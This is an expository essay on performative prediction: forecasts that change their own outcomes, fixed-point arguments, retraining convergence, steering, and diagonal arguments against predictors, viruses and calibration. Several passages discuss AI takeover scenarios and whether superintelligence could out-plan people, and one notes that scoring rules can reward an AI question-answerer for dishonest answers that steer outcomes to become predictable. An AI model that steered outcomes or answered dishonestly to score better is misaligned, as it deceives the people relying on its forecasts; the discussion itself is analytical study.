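# Limits of AI advantage where predictions change the outcomes they target

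## Problems that respond to their solutions

Some problems change when someone solves them. If a traffic service publishes a forecast that a road will be empty, every driver who reads it has a reason to take that road, and the road fills up. The forecast may still have been sound when the service made it. Mathematical problems are different, because whether a statement about prime numbers is true does not depend on who tries to prove it or on what anyone does with the proof.

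AI has recently done very well on problems that don't change in response to their solutions. By late November 2026, AI systems had solved or helped to solve dozens of open mathematical problems, according to the blogger djbinder in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved with its model Claude, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). These gains are permanent because, as djbinder writes, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". It is much less clear how far the same ability extends to problems that do change in response to their solutions.

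In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 AI agents, all running on the same small GPT model, choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each round, the agents read the same broadcast. When it only named the road that had been less crowded the day before, they divided fairly evenly and a typical run averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents now chose the other road to avoid the predicted rush, which made the prediction false. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its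 trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did.

More reasoning was not a dependable cure. When Ezaki and colleagues let the same model reason before choosing, its average under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, went the other way: with reasoning on, it jammed one road in all ten runs, even in the five where the agents read only the bare tip. The number of readers mattered too. In groups of 20 where everyone else got plain travel times, warning five agents brought the average down from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 pushed it up to 95. (Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.)

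Human groups of 20 who read the same tip and warning stayed almost evenly split between the roads, and their trips averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which may explain the even split. In a mixed group of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. The agents had become predictable, and the people benefited whether or not they understood what the agents were doing.

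City traffic shows a related effect, at least in simulation. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combines real road networks and travel data with route recommendations from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. As more drivers follow the recommendations, their routes concentrate on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, the services cut carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers use them, but the benefit weakens, disappears or reverses as more drivers do.

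A responsive problem is one whose environment changes because someone uses a prediction or a solution. The causal effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts is usually called performativity. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the traffic forecast as an example of a prediction that undermines itself and the video recommendation as one that makes itself true. When a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that performativity made economic forecasting impossible.

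An adaptive opponent observes a strategy and changes behaviour to defeat it, like a burglar who learns the hours of the night guard's rounds. This is a harder case than drivers responding to a traffic forecast. Drivers want to get home and do not care whether the forecast comes true, but an opponent looks for whichever response does the most damage.

### Missing data, chaos and response

Predictions fail for other reasons as well, and people often run these together. They need different remedies.

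Forecasts sometimes fail because the forecaster lacks good data. This explanation is surprisingly hard to rule out, as the machine-learning researcher Recht points out in *The Unpredictability Conundrum* (2025). Even when nobody in a competition can predict an outcome, a sceptic can answer that the dataset had gaps or did not really measure the thing in question. A record of failure is therefore weak evidence that prediction is impossible, and a more capable forecaster with better measurements may succeed.

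Chaos limits prediction in a different way, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates this growth for a ball bouncing between three round bumpers. If the bumpers have a radius of 2 centimetres and stand 5 centimetres apart, an error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million, after 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it. Better instruments help only a little. Measuring the position five times as precisely extends the prediction by one bounce, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends it by about four. Weather is similar, in that simulations of the atmosphere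 do worse than a guess from historical averages beyond about ten days.

Neither explanation fits the traffic forecast. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Ismael describes a case in which the only obstacle is the prediction's effect on the outcome. It starts from an imaginary being that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, which knows the state of every particle and can calculate the entire future of a deterministic world. The being has to announce its prediction to a device that does the opposite, such as a lamp with a circuit that turns it off if the being announces "on" and turns it on if the being announces "off". Such a lamp is easy to build and involves no randomness. The being has all the data and makes no errors for chaos to magnify, but it still cannot announce a correct prediction. It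 could predict the lamp's state privately by announcing one state and expecting the other.

As a rough test, if a forecast would be equally accurate whether published or kept secret, its failures come from the data or from chaos. Rain forecasts are an example, because publishing one does not change whether it rains. Forecasts of many real systems fail for several reasons at once, though. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests that traffic flow may sometimes be chaotic in its own right, which would make some jams hard to foresee even if no driver saw a forecast. It also suggests that markets are probably better described as "anti-inductive" than as chaotic, because people look for patterns in them and act on what they find.

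### The argument from chaos

One argument for a limit on what AI can do rests on chaos alone. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a superintelligence with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Its measurements have finite precision, its calculations have some numerical error, and thermal and quantum noise add uncertainty that nothing can remove. In a chaotic system, these small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Because planning relies on forecasts, they conclude that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in such systems.

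AI Impacts illustrates the claim with three games. In tic-tac-toe, people already play perfectly, so greater intelligence gives no advantage. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, and machines have outplayed the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is like pinball, because neurons can behave chaotically, and that this could make people harder to manipulate. They allow that intelligence could still help, since the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

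Critics dispute the inference that limits on forecasting imply limits on planning. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that brings it back, and keep it away from the bumpers as far as they can, instead of trying to predict 12 bounces. Heninger describes this technique too but takes it as a sign of the limit; the critics answer that players who use it achieve enormous scores. Speed can also replace long-range forecasting, since a controller that corrects a system every millisecond needs to forecast only a millisecond ahead.

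*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that every step of the argument from chaos applies equally to humans, yet humans make long plans and carry them out. Chaos would protect people from a superior AI only if humanity had already found nearly all the usable regularity in the world and the chaotic parts could be neither avoided nor controlled. Some chaotic systems can be controlled. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, steadily upright.

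This kind of control requires continual intervention. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather somewhat, for example by seeding clouds, but controlling it would mean adjusting the inputs every day because the uncertainty keeps growing back. The group still accepts that intelligence gives some advantage in chaotic systems, and it doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

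On the general question, the critics have the better case. Heninger and Johnson establish a limit on forecasts, but good pinball players show that such a limit need not restrict results. Avoidance and control work in these examples partly because neither the ball nor the pendulum changes its behaviour to counter a strategy. A rival who watched the flippers might remove the ramp before the next shot. A superior AI could avoid or control every chaotic system it met and still face opponents who change their behaviour once they see what it is doing. Neither the argument from chaos nor the replies to it cover that case.

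### Three ways to close a problem

If a problem can change after someone has solved it, "solved" is too vague a word. A problem can be closed in three senses.

A problem is solved for good if no opponent can make the solution stop working. Avoiding a loss at tic-tac-toe is one example. A child who has learned to force a draw will lose only through carelessness, even against a supercomputer.

A problem of this kind is bounded if its losses cannot exceed a known level. A shopkeeper who leaves no more than 100 pounds in the till overnight can still be robbed, but thieves cannot take more than that from the till in one night, however ingenious they are. The shopkeeper does not need to predict how they will get in.

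A problem is held if it stays under control only while effort continues. Spam is an example. Senders change their wording to get past filters, and the filters' makers update them in response. If the makers stopped, spam would soon reach inboxes again.

A cleverer opponent gains nothing against a problem that is closed for good, and at most the bound against a bounded one. If a problem is merely held, a better opponent increases the effort needed to hold it, and may at some point make that effort too great to continue. These limits apply only to the problem as someone has stated it. An opponent may still find a way around it, as when a thief ignores the till and takes the stock, or a tic-tac-toe player cheats.

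### Why the question matters for catastrophic risk

Some accounts of AI catastrophe assume that a system far more capable than people would beat them wherever the two compete. It would break into computers more or less at will, make the money it needed by trading, and out-plan anyone who tried to stop it. AI Impacts cites these takeover scenarios as a major reason to ask how far human skill can be exceeded. People might not be at much of a disadvantage if they are already near the ceiling in many of the skills that matter, but they would be at a serious one if they are far below it. It is also disputed whether a series of such victories would add up to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others.

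Some hopes for AI rest on a similar assumption in favour of defenders. The hope is that AI systems will become so good at finding and repairing software flaws that attackers run out of ways in, and the computers that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on become safe.

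## When a published prediction can still come true

In 1928, Morgenstern argued that performativity makes economic forecasting impossible when a forecast is published with enough authority and reach to change what people do. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he thought predictions about society in general had the same problem. If he was right, better data, better statistical methods and a more capable forecaster would not help.

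The argument shows that a published forecast moves its target, but not that the forecast will always be wrong. A forecaster who understood how people would react could publish the number that will be correct once they have reacted. Whether such a number exists is a mathematical question.

### The fixed-point argument

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, examined whether a public prediction of prices can still come true when people react to it. In the same year, Herbert Simon examined the same question for elections, where a forecast may attract voters to the candidate who is ahead or rally them behind the one who is losing. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome has fixed limits and responds to the prediction continuously, without jumps.

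The response function R gives the outcome, R(y), that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction y. A fixed point is a prediction that comes true after publication, meaning R(y) = y.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bypass, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody), and the actual share changes with the published forecast but never jumps. The actual share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So as the forecast rises gradually from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point, and that is the number to publish. Simon's version was a drawing in which a line from the left side of a square to the right side, drawn without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal.

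### Finding the fixed point

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it. The obvious method is repeated correction, in which the service publishes a forecast, sees what happens, and publishes that outcome as its next forecast. How well this works depends on how drivers respond to each forecast.

The first example is a mild response, R(y) = 0.8 − 0.5y. If the service forecasts 0, 80% of drivers take the bypass, and each 10-point increase in the forecast lowers that share by 5 percentage points. Setting y equal to 0.8 − 0.5y gives 1.5y = 0.8, so the fixed point is about 0.533.

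If the drivers react three times as strongly, R(y) = 1.25 − 1.5y, with any result above 1 counted as 1 and any result below 0 counted as 0. The fixed point is 0.5.

Finally, suppose every driver takes the bypass if the forecast is below 0.5 and nobody does if it is 0.5 or more. This response jumps at 0.5, so the proof does not apply. There is no fixed point, because a forecast below 0.5 produces an outcome of 1 and any other forecast produces 0.

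If the service starts with a forecast of 0.6 in each case, repeated correction gives these forecasts:

| Correction | Mild response | Strong response | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.725 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.163 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.534 | 1 | 1 |

Each correction halves the error under the mild response but makes it 50% larger under the strong one, where the forecasts end up swinging between 0 and 1 permanently. Even then, a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct. A service that moved only halfway towards each new outcome would publish 0.475, 0.506 and 0.498, and would soon settle. One that guessed the response was a straight line could work out the fixed point from the first two outcomes. A more skilful forecaster therefore does better here.

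Skill doesn't help with the jump, because there is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that would come true once published. These drivers behave like the lamp that turns off when the predictor announces "on". The best possible forecast is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5.

Every real response jumps a little because the number of drivers is always a whole number, but small jumps do little harm. If no jump exceeds one percentage point, some forecast will be within a point of the actual outcome. Large jumps arise when many people act on the same threshold, and in a varied population the thresholds usually differ. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, the AI agents all ran on one model and mostly moved together, so they were closer to the large-jump case than the human drivers were.

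### What the forecaster has to know

The harder objection is that a correct prediction may exist without the forecaster ever learning what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R, and therefore every equation that describes the market, including how far suppliers believe the forecast. A different degree of belief gives a different fixed point. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of the analysis to a farm commodity market. Under suitable conditions, the price in that market settles down if the public forecast is perfect but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is slightly off.

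A published prediction can come true more easily in Palacio-Vera's own model, because people in it revise their expectations after each error. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Others are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of people are hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how many people will believe it.

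If nearly everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. For example, depositors who believe a forecast that their bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. They might equally have believed a forecast that it would survive, and that forecast could also have come true. Such a forecast is correct more because the forecaster chose the outcome than because they foresaw it.

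Uncertainty weakens the 1954 result further. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. A correct forecast therefore exists when the outcome responds continuously to a single published number, but real forecasting problems do not always reduce to that form.

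### Models that change their own data

The forecasters of the 1950s published one figure for a whole market or electorate. A modern bank uses a model to make a separate prediction about each applicant, and acts on every prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, extended the earlier ideas to this setting. Its main tool is the distribution map, which matches each possible model with the data that would result from using it. The map is the counterpart of R, which applies to a single forecast.

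When a model's predictions change the outcomes, the model can be good in two senses. It is stable if it has the lowest error on the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data would return the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is tested on the data that would result from its own use.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these differ. The same calculation works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have good records and half have bad ones. If forecasts had no effect, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. But the bank offers better terms to people it expects to repay, which makes repayment easier. In this example, for every 10 percentage points a forecast is above or below 50%, the true repayment rate rises or falls by 2 points.

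A model trained on the old data forecasts that 70% of the good group will repay, and 74% do. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where the model is stable because 75% repay. The optimal model forecasts 83% for the good group and 17% for the bad one, but 77% and 23% repay. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188. Its more extreme forecasts push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each applicant's behaviour easier to predict.

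Optimal models are harder to find and recognise than stable ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bank needs only the data its model produced to check whether the model is stable. To know that the model is optimal, the bank would have to know how applicants would have behaved under every other model.

### When retraining settles down

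Organisations usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect the data the current model produced, fit the best model to those data, deploy it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model under a condition on three quantities.

Sensitivity, written ε, is a property of the population that limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If the model's parameters change by some amount, the data can move by at most ε times that amount. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by "earth mover's distance", which treats the data as a heap of soil and measures how much shovelling it would take to turn the old heap into the new one.

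The other two quantities describe the loss, the formula that scores a model's errors. Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, like a bowl. A bowl has one lowest point, so there is one best model for any given data, and the more steeply the bowl curves, the less that model changes when the data shift a little. Smoothness, β, caps how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes.

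Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold.

The traffic forecasts fit this rule. For the squared error of a single number, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1, and ε is the steepest slope of R. The forecasts converge under the mild response, which has a slope of 0.5, but not under the strong response, which has a slope of 1.5. At the jump, no finite value of ε is large enough.

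Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Their example without strong convexity replaces the bowl with a straight line. The lowest point of a sloping line is always at one end of the permitted range, and a slight change in the data can reverse the slope. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 for ever, however weakly the population responds, even though a stable model exists at 0. If the loss is not smooth, a small shift in the data can change its slope abruptly and throw the next model far off. If ε is γ/β or more, the population may move too much for retraining to catch up, as the drivers with the strong response did. In each case failure is possible but not certain.

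Retraining can converge on an inaccurate model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which it converges on the model with the highest error. But when predictions affect the data only weakly, and the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one.

Retraining can settle on the forecast with the largest error. Suppose a video site forecasts each new video's chance of becoming a hit and uses the forecast to decide how prominently to display the video. If the forecast is 50%, half the videos become hits. Each 10-point change in the forecast moves the true chance 8 points in the same direction. This response of 0.8 is below the threshold of 1, so retraining settles at 50%. The forecast then matches the hit rate, and the site sees no reason in the data to change it. Yet the squared error is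 0.25, the highest possible when every video gets the same forecast. If the site forecast 100% for every video, 90% would become hits and the error would fall to 0.10.

### Learning and steering

The video site can more than halve its error without learning anything about videos. This is steering, which means lowering prediction error by moving the world towards the prediction instead of learning more about the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express a new model's error after deployment as its error on today's data plus the change in its error when the data move in response. Learning reduces the first part and steering reduces the second.

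Accuracy is a misleading measure when a prediction can change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can give them extra care. If the care works, the patient stays at home and the prediction turns out false, so the model appears less accurate the more patients it helps. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors who believe it may withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the prediction turns out true.

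The same problem arises for an AI that only answers questions, if people act on its answers. Developers might reward such a system with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest probability earns the best expected score as long as the answer does not affect the outcome. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that when the answer does affect the outcome, the score improves both when the answer is closer to the truth and when it makes the outcome more predictable. The best-scoring answer may therefore be dishonest, as with the bank's forecast of 83%. In the follow-up, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider a different training method, which ignores the answer's effect on the outcome when it adjusts the system. Retraining also ignores that effect, which is why it leads to stable models rather than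 optimal ones.

To steer outcomes deliberately by choosing the best forecast, a bank must know how applicants would respond to forecasts it has never made. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, showed that data on past forecasts and outcomes do not, in general, reveal this. If the old model always gave the same forecast to applicants with the same record, nobody can tell from the data whether the record or the forecast caused the outcome. The forecast's effect can be measured if, for example, the old forecasts contained some randomness or came in a few separate grades.

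Greater intelligence cannot find a distinction in data that do not contain it. Even a more capable forecaster may have to experiment by publishing different forecasts and waiting for people to react, though it would presumably need fewer experiments and could choose them better.

Some forecasters can gain more from steering than others. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm. They prove that the gain from steering, compared with fitting the best model to current data, cannot exceed a fixed multiple of this power. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering and can only learn from the data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a small trader who has to accept the market price.

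Competition reduces this power. Morgenstern noticed that a single dominant forecaster affects events differently from several competing ones. In the simplified market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, each firm's power falls to zero when two firms offer interchangeable services. If the firms collude, they regain their power because they can move the population together.

Some firms appear to have considerable power to steer outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a rough estimate of Google's influence over a site that compares shopping prices. Online experiments found that moving the top search result down the page could distort its traffic by as much as 66%. The estimate assumes that Google supplies 80% of the site's search visitors, that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than for the top position. Multiplying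 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.66 gives about 30% of the site's incoming traffic. Only the 66% comes from an experiment, so the total is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the other three figures. A firm or an AI system can also use steering to gain other kinds of power.

### Calibrated forecasts and their cost

The guarantees for retraining require a gentle response to predictions, and the 1954 proof requires at least a continuous one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, drops both requirements by requiring calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proved that a learning algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, up to a small error, even if the response jumps and is unknown to the forecaster. Outcomes only have to stay within fixed limits.

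This matters in practice because organisations often create jumps themselves. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to the student.

One suitable algorithm, K29, adds up past errors for each possible forecast, giving more weight to occasions with similar forecasts and circumstances. It then picks the forecast at which the overshoots and undershoots cancel. If no forecast makes them cancel, it forecasts 1 when outcomes have run too high and 0 when they have run too low. As a result, errors cannot build up quickly in one direction, whatever the outcomes. After a training period, the forecaster picks one of the rules from that period at random for each new prediction. The average error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so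 a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller.

The random choice is what gets round the jump. Consider again the drivers who all take the bypass if the forecast is below 0.5 and all avoid it otherwise. A service could publish 0.5 on half of the days, chosen at random, and a hair less than 0.5 on the rest. The bypass would be empty on the first kind of day and full on the second, so the average outcome would be 0.5, in line with the average forecast. The service would be calibrated, at least for anyone who cannot tell the two forecasts apart, and useless to a driver deciding which road to take. (Randomising can also help against an opponent, but that is a different problem.)

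In an even worse example from Perdomo, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast whenever the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A calibrated forecaster stays near 50%, with a squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible. Someone who always forecast 0% would be wrong only 1% of the time, with a squared error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

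That remedy needs some care because accuracy alone cannot determine which outcome is better, so someone has to decide. For example, a school could reach the same low error by forecasting a 0% chance of graduating for every student or a 100% chance for every student, but hardly anybody would graduate in the first case and almost everybody would in the second.

### People with aims of their own

Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, but he wrongly inferred that the forecast must fail. If the response to the forecast is continuous, some forecast of a single quantity will come true. If the response is also weak, simple retraining will usually find such a forecast. If the response jumps, a forecaster can still be right on average.

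All of this assumes that the response stays the same while the forecaster learns about it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the population in the basic theory has no memory and reacts to each new model as though it were the first. Drivers misled by a forecast last week would respond to the same forecast in the same way today. Researchers have extended the theory to populations that change over time, but these results also require the response to be well behaved.

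Performative prediction also assumes a smooth response instead of modelling people's aims, which is its main difference from related approaches according to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025). In models that include aims, the response can be abrupt. In strategic classification, for example, loan applicants alter their records to win approval if the benefit outweighs the effort. An applicant just below the cut-off makes the effort and one far below it does not, so the response changes sharply between them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that in the standard version of this model, stable points disappear if even a small fraction of applicants do not act strategically.

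People can do more when they coordinate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a group that plants a rare signal in its data, such as a hidden watermark in its videos, and attaches the label it wants the platform to learn. The strategy works because the platform is good at learning from data. Suppose the group makes up 1% of the population and the signal occurs naturally in one case in 10,000. If the platform learns the best possible predictor from the combined data, it will give the desired label to at least 99% of items that carry the signal.

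Even in this group, applicants want loans and video makers want viewers, and they would be content with an accurate prediction that gave them these. But in Morgenstern's own example, the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, Holmes escapes only if Moriarty predicts the wrong station.

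## When an opponent can read the prediction

In Morgenstern's story, Moriarty has to guess which of two stations Holmes will get off at. If Moriarty guesses by a fixed rule and Holmes can work through the same rule, Holmes gets off at the other station. A cleverer rule does not help, because Holmes can work through that one too. Unlike the drivers, Holmes wants the prediction to be false, and he can make it false once he knows what it is.

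### The diagonal argument

Ismael's lamp, which turns off whenever the predictor announces "on", defeats the predictor in the same way. Mathematicians call this the diagonal argument, after a version that uses a table. Suppose the table has a row for every available rule for predicting rain and a column for each day. Its diagonal contains rule 1's prediction for day 1, rule 2's prediction for day 2, and so on. If the weather each day is the opposite of that day's diagonal entry, rule 1 is wrong on day 1, rule 2 is wrong on day 2, and no rule is right every day. Georg Cantor used this argument in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every real number. Alan Turing used it in the 1930s to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

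These arguments require only that the predictor give a definite answer and that the opponent learn it before acting. The opponent doesn't need intelligence, so even a lamp with the right wiring can be the opponent.

### A virus that consults the detector

The computer scientist Fred Cohen applied the argument to computer viruses, which are programs that spread by copying themselves into other programs. Suppose a company sells a perfect detector, which always finishes and correctly labels any program "virus" or "clean". *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) describes a program that runs the detector on its own code. If the label is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and the detector is wrong. If the label is "clean", the program infects other programs, so the detector is wrong in that case too. The company could improve its detector, but an attacker could then write a new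 program that runs the improved version.

A perfect virus detector would be impossible even if programs were barred from consulting it. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives a second proof, based on Turing's result that nothing can determine for every program whether it finishes. Any program can be changed to write only to temporary files, so that it cannot infect anything, and then given a final step that does infect other files. The changed program is a virus only if the original finishes, so a perfect virus detector could determine which programs finish, contradicting Turing's result.

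Cohen also considered detecting viruses by watching what programs do instead of reading their code, and found the same difficulty. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, counts as a virus by Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether that is legitimate depends on the compiler's input, so a detector would have to judge the input, which is as hard as judging a program.

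These proofs rule out less than they seem to. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, Chess and White spell out the definition of detection that Cohen's proof relies on, under which the detector must finish and answer correctly for every program. The proof does not cover a detector that is allowed to raise false alarms. For example, a detector could clear only the programs it can show to be harmless and flag the rest. It would flag Cohen's program, which would then do nothing, so the flag would be a false alarm, but one that would matter to few users. It is hard to keep false alarms rare enough for people to tolerate. Evans adds that real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could decide whether any program finishes by running it for long enough, although this would take an astronomical number of steps.

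Cohen concluded that a detector can be built for any given virus, but that some virus can evade any given detector. If a detector looks for programs whose first line is 1234567, an attacker can change the line to 123456. Cohen suggested flagging programs that make unusually many rare requests to the system, but pointed out that an attacker who knew the threshold would stay below it. A threshold that kept changing would be harder to discover. In all these cases, whoever moves second and knows what the other side has done has the advantage. Defenders can keep viruses in check, but they cannot permanently solve the problem through detection alone.

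### Forecasters who always lose

Forecasters who give probabilities are harder to contradict, because one dry day does not refute a 70% forecast of rain. The natural test is calibration over many days. In the early 1980s, the statistician Philip Dawid asked whether any forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather.

Oakes (1985) answered with a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Suppose nature sees the forecast before setting the chance of rain. If the forecast is 50% or less, nature adds 50 percentage points. If it is above 50%, nature subtracts it from 100%. A forecast of 20% then leads to a 70% chance of rain, and a forecast of 80% leads to a 20% chance. No forecast matches the chance that follows it, because the response function jumps at 50% and has no fixed point.

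Dawid's reply the same year used a harsher opponent, who makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Under Oakes's rule, a forecast of 51% is off by only two points. Foster and Hart (2018) point out in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that the average error against Dawid's opponent is at least 50 points whatever the forecaster does.

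*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) strengthened the result. Two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. The first wants a given forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it. The second player can always win, so failure is typical in the topological sense. Yet Bayesian forecasters, who start with a probability for every possible record and update it as data arrive, are certain that they will be calibrated. Belot takes this as a reason to doubt that such certainty is rational. The finding is a weaker reason to distrust actual weather forecasts, because "typical" in this sense does not measure how often such records occur, and real weather does not depend on the forecast.

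In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) showed that an opponent can defeat a predictor while being hardly more complicated than the predictor itself. He considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. For any such predictor, another program can run it, output the opposite digit, add that digit to the sequence and repeat, so the predictor is always wrong. This opponent needs only a few lines of code beyond the predictor's own.

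This limits how general a simple predictor can be. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited data and computing time. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string followed by endless zeros, but they fail on some simple ones.

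A more capable predictor is therefore no safer against an opponent who can run a copy of it. The opponent does not have to be capable, but does need the copy and enough computing power to run it. Keeping a predictor secret can protect it, because someone who has only a vague idea of how it works cannot follow Legg's recipe.

### Hiding the draw

A forecaster can hide a coin toss more easily than a whole method. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated against any opponent. In the usual form of this contest, described by Gupta and Ramdas (2022) in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because it "cannot be true", and it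 appeared seven years after the first technical report.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day and announces a 45% chance of rain on heads and 55% on tails. The opponent knows this but has to choose the weather before the toss. The opponent wants rain only on days with the lower forecast, but can't tell which days those will be, so in the long run it rains about equally often on days with either forecast. If it rains half the time, each forecast is off by only five points, and moving the two forecasts closer together would reduce the error further. If the opponent makes it rain more often, the forecaster can raise both numbers.

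*Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) describes randomising as a way to hide each forecast until the outcome is fixed, and shows that this works for any given set of statistical tests as well as for calibration. But Legg notes that randomising improves a predictor only from always wrong to right about half the time, because an opponent who can estimate its probabilities will choose whichever digit it is less likely to predict.

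The guarantee fails if the opponent learns the forecast before acting. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can calculate the forecast. Foster and Hart found that even then a forecaster can meet a looser standard, which groups nearby forecasts together before comparing them with the outcomes. Against Dawid's opponent, a forecaster could alternate between 50.01% and 49.99% and be right on average, like the traffic service that switched between two nearly equal forecasts for the bypass.

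### Why calibration is a weak success

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to take an umbrella.

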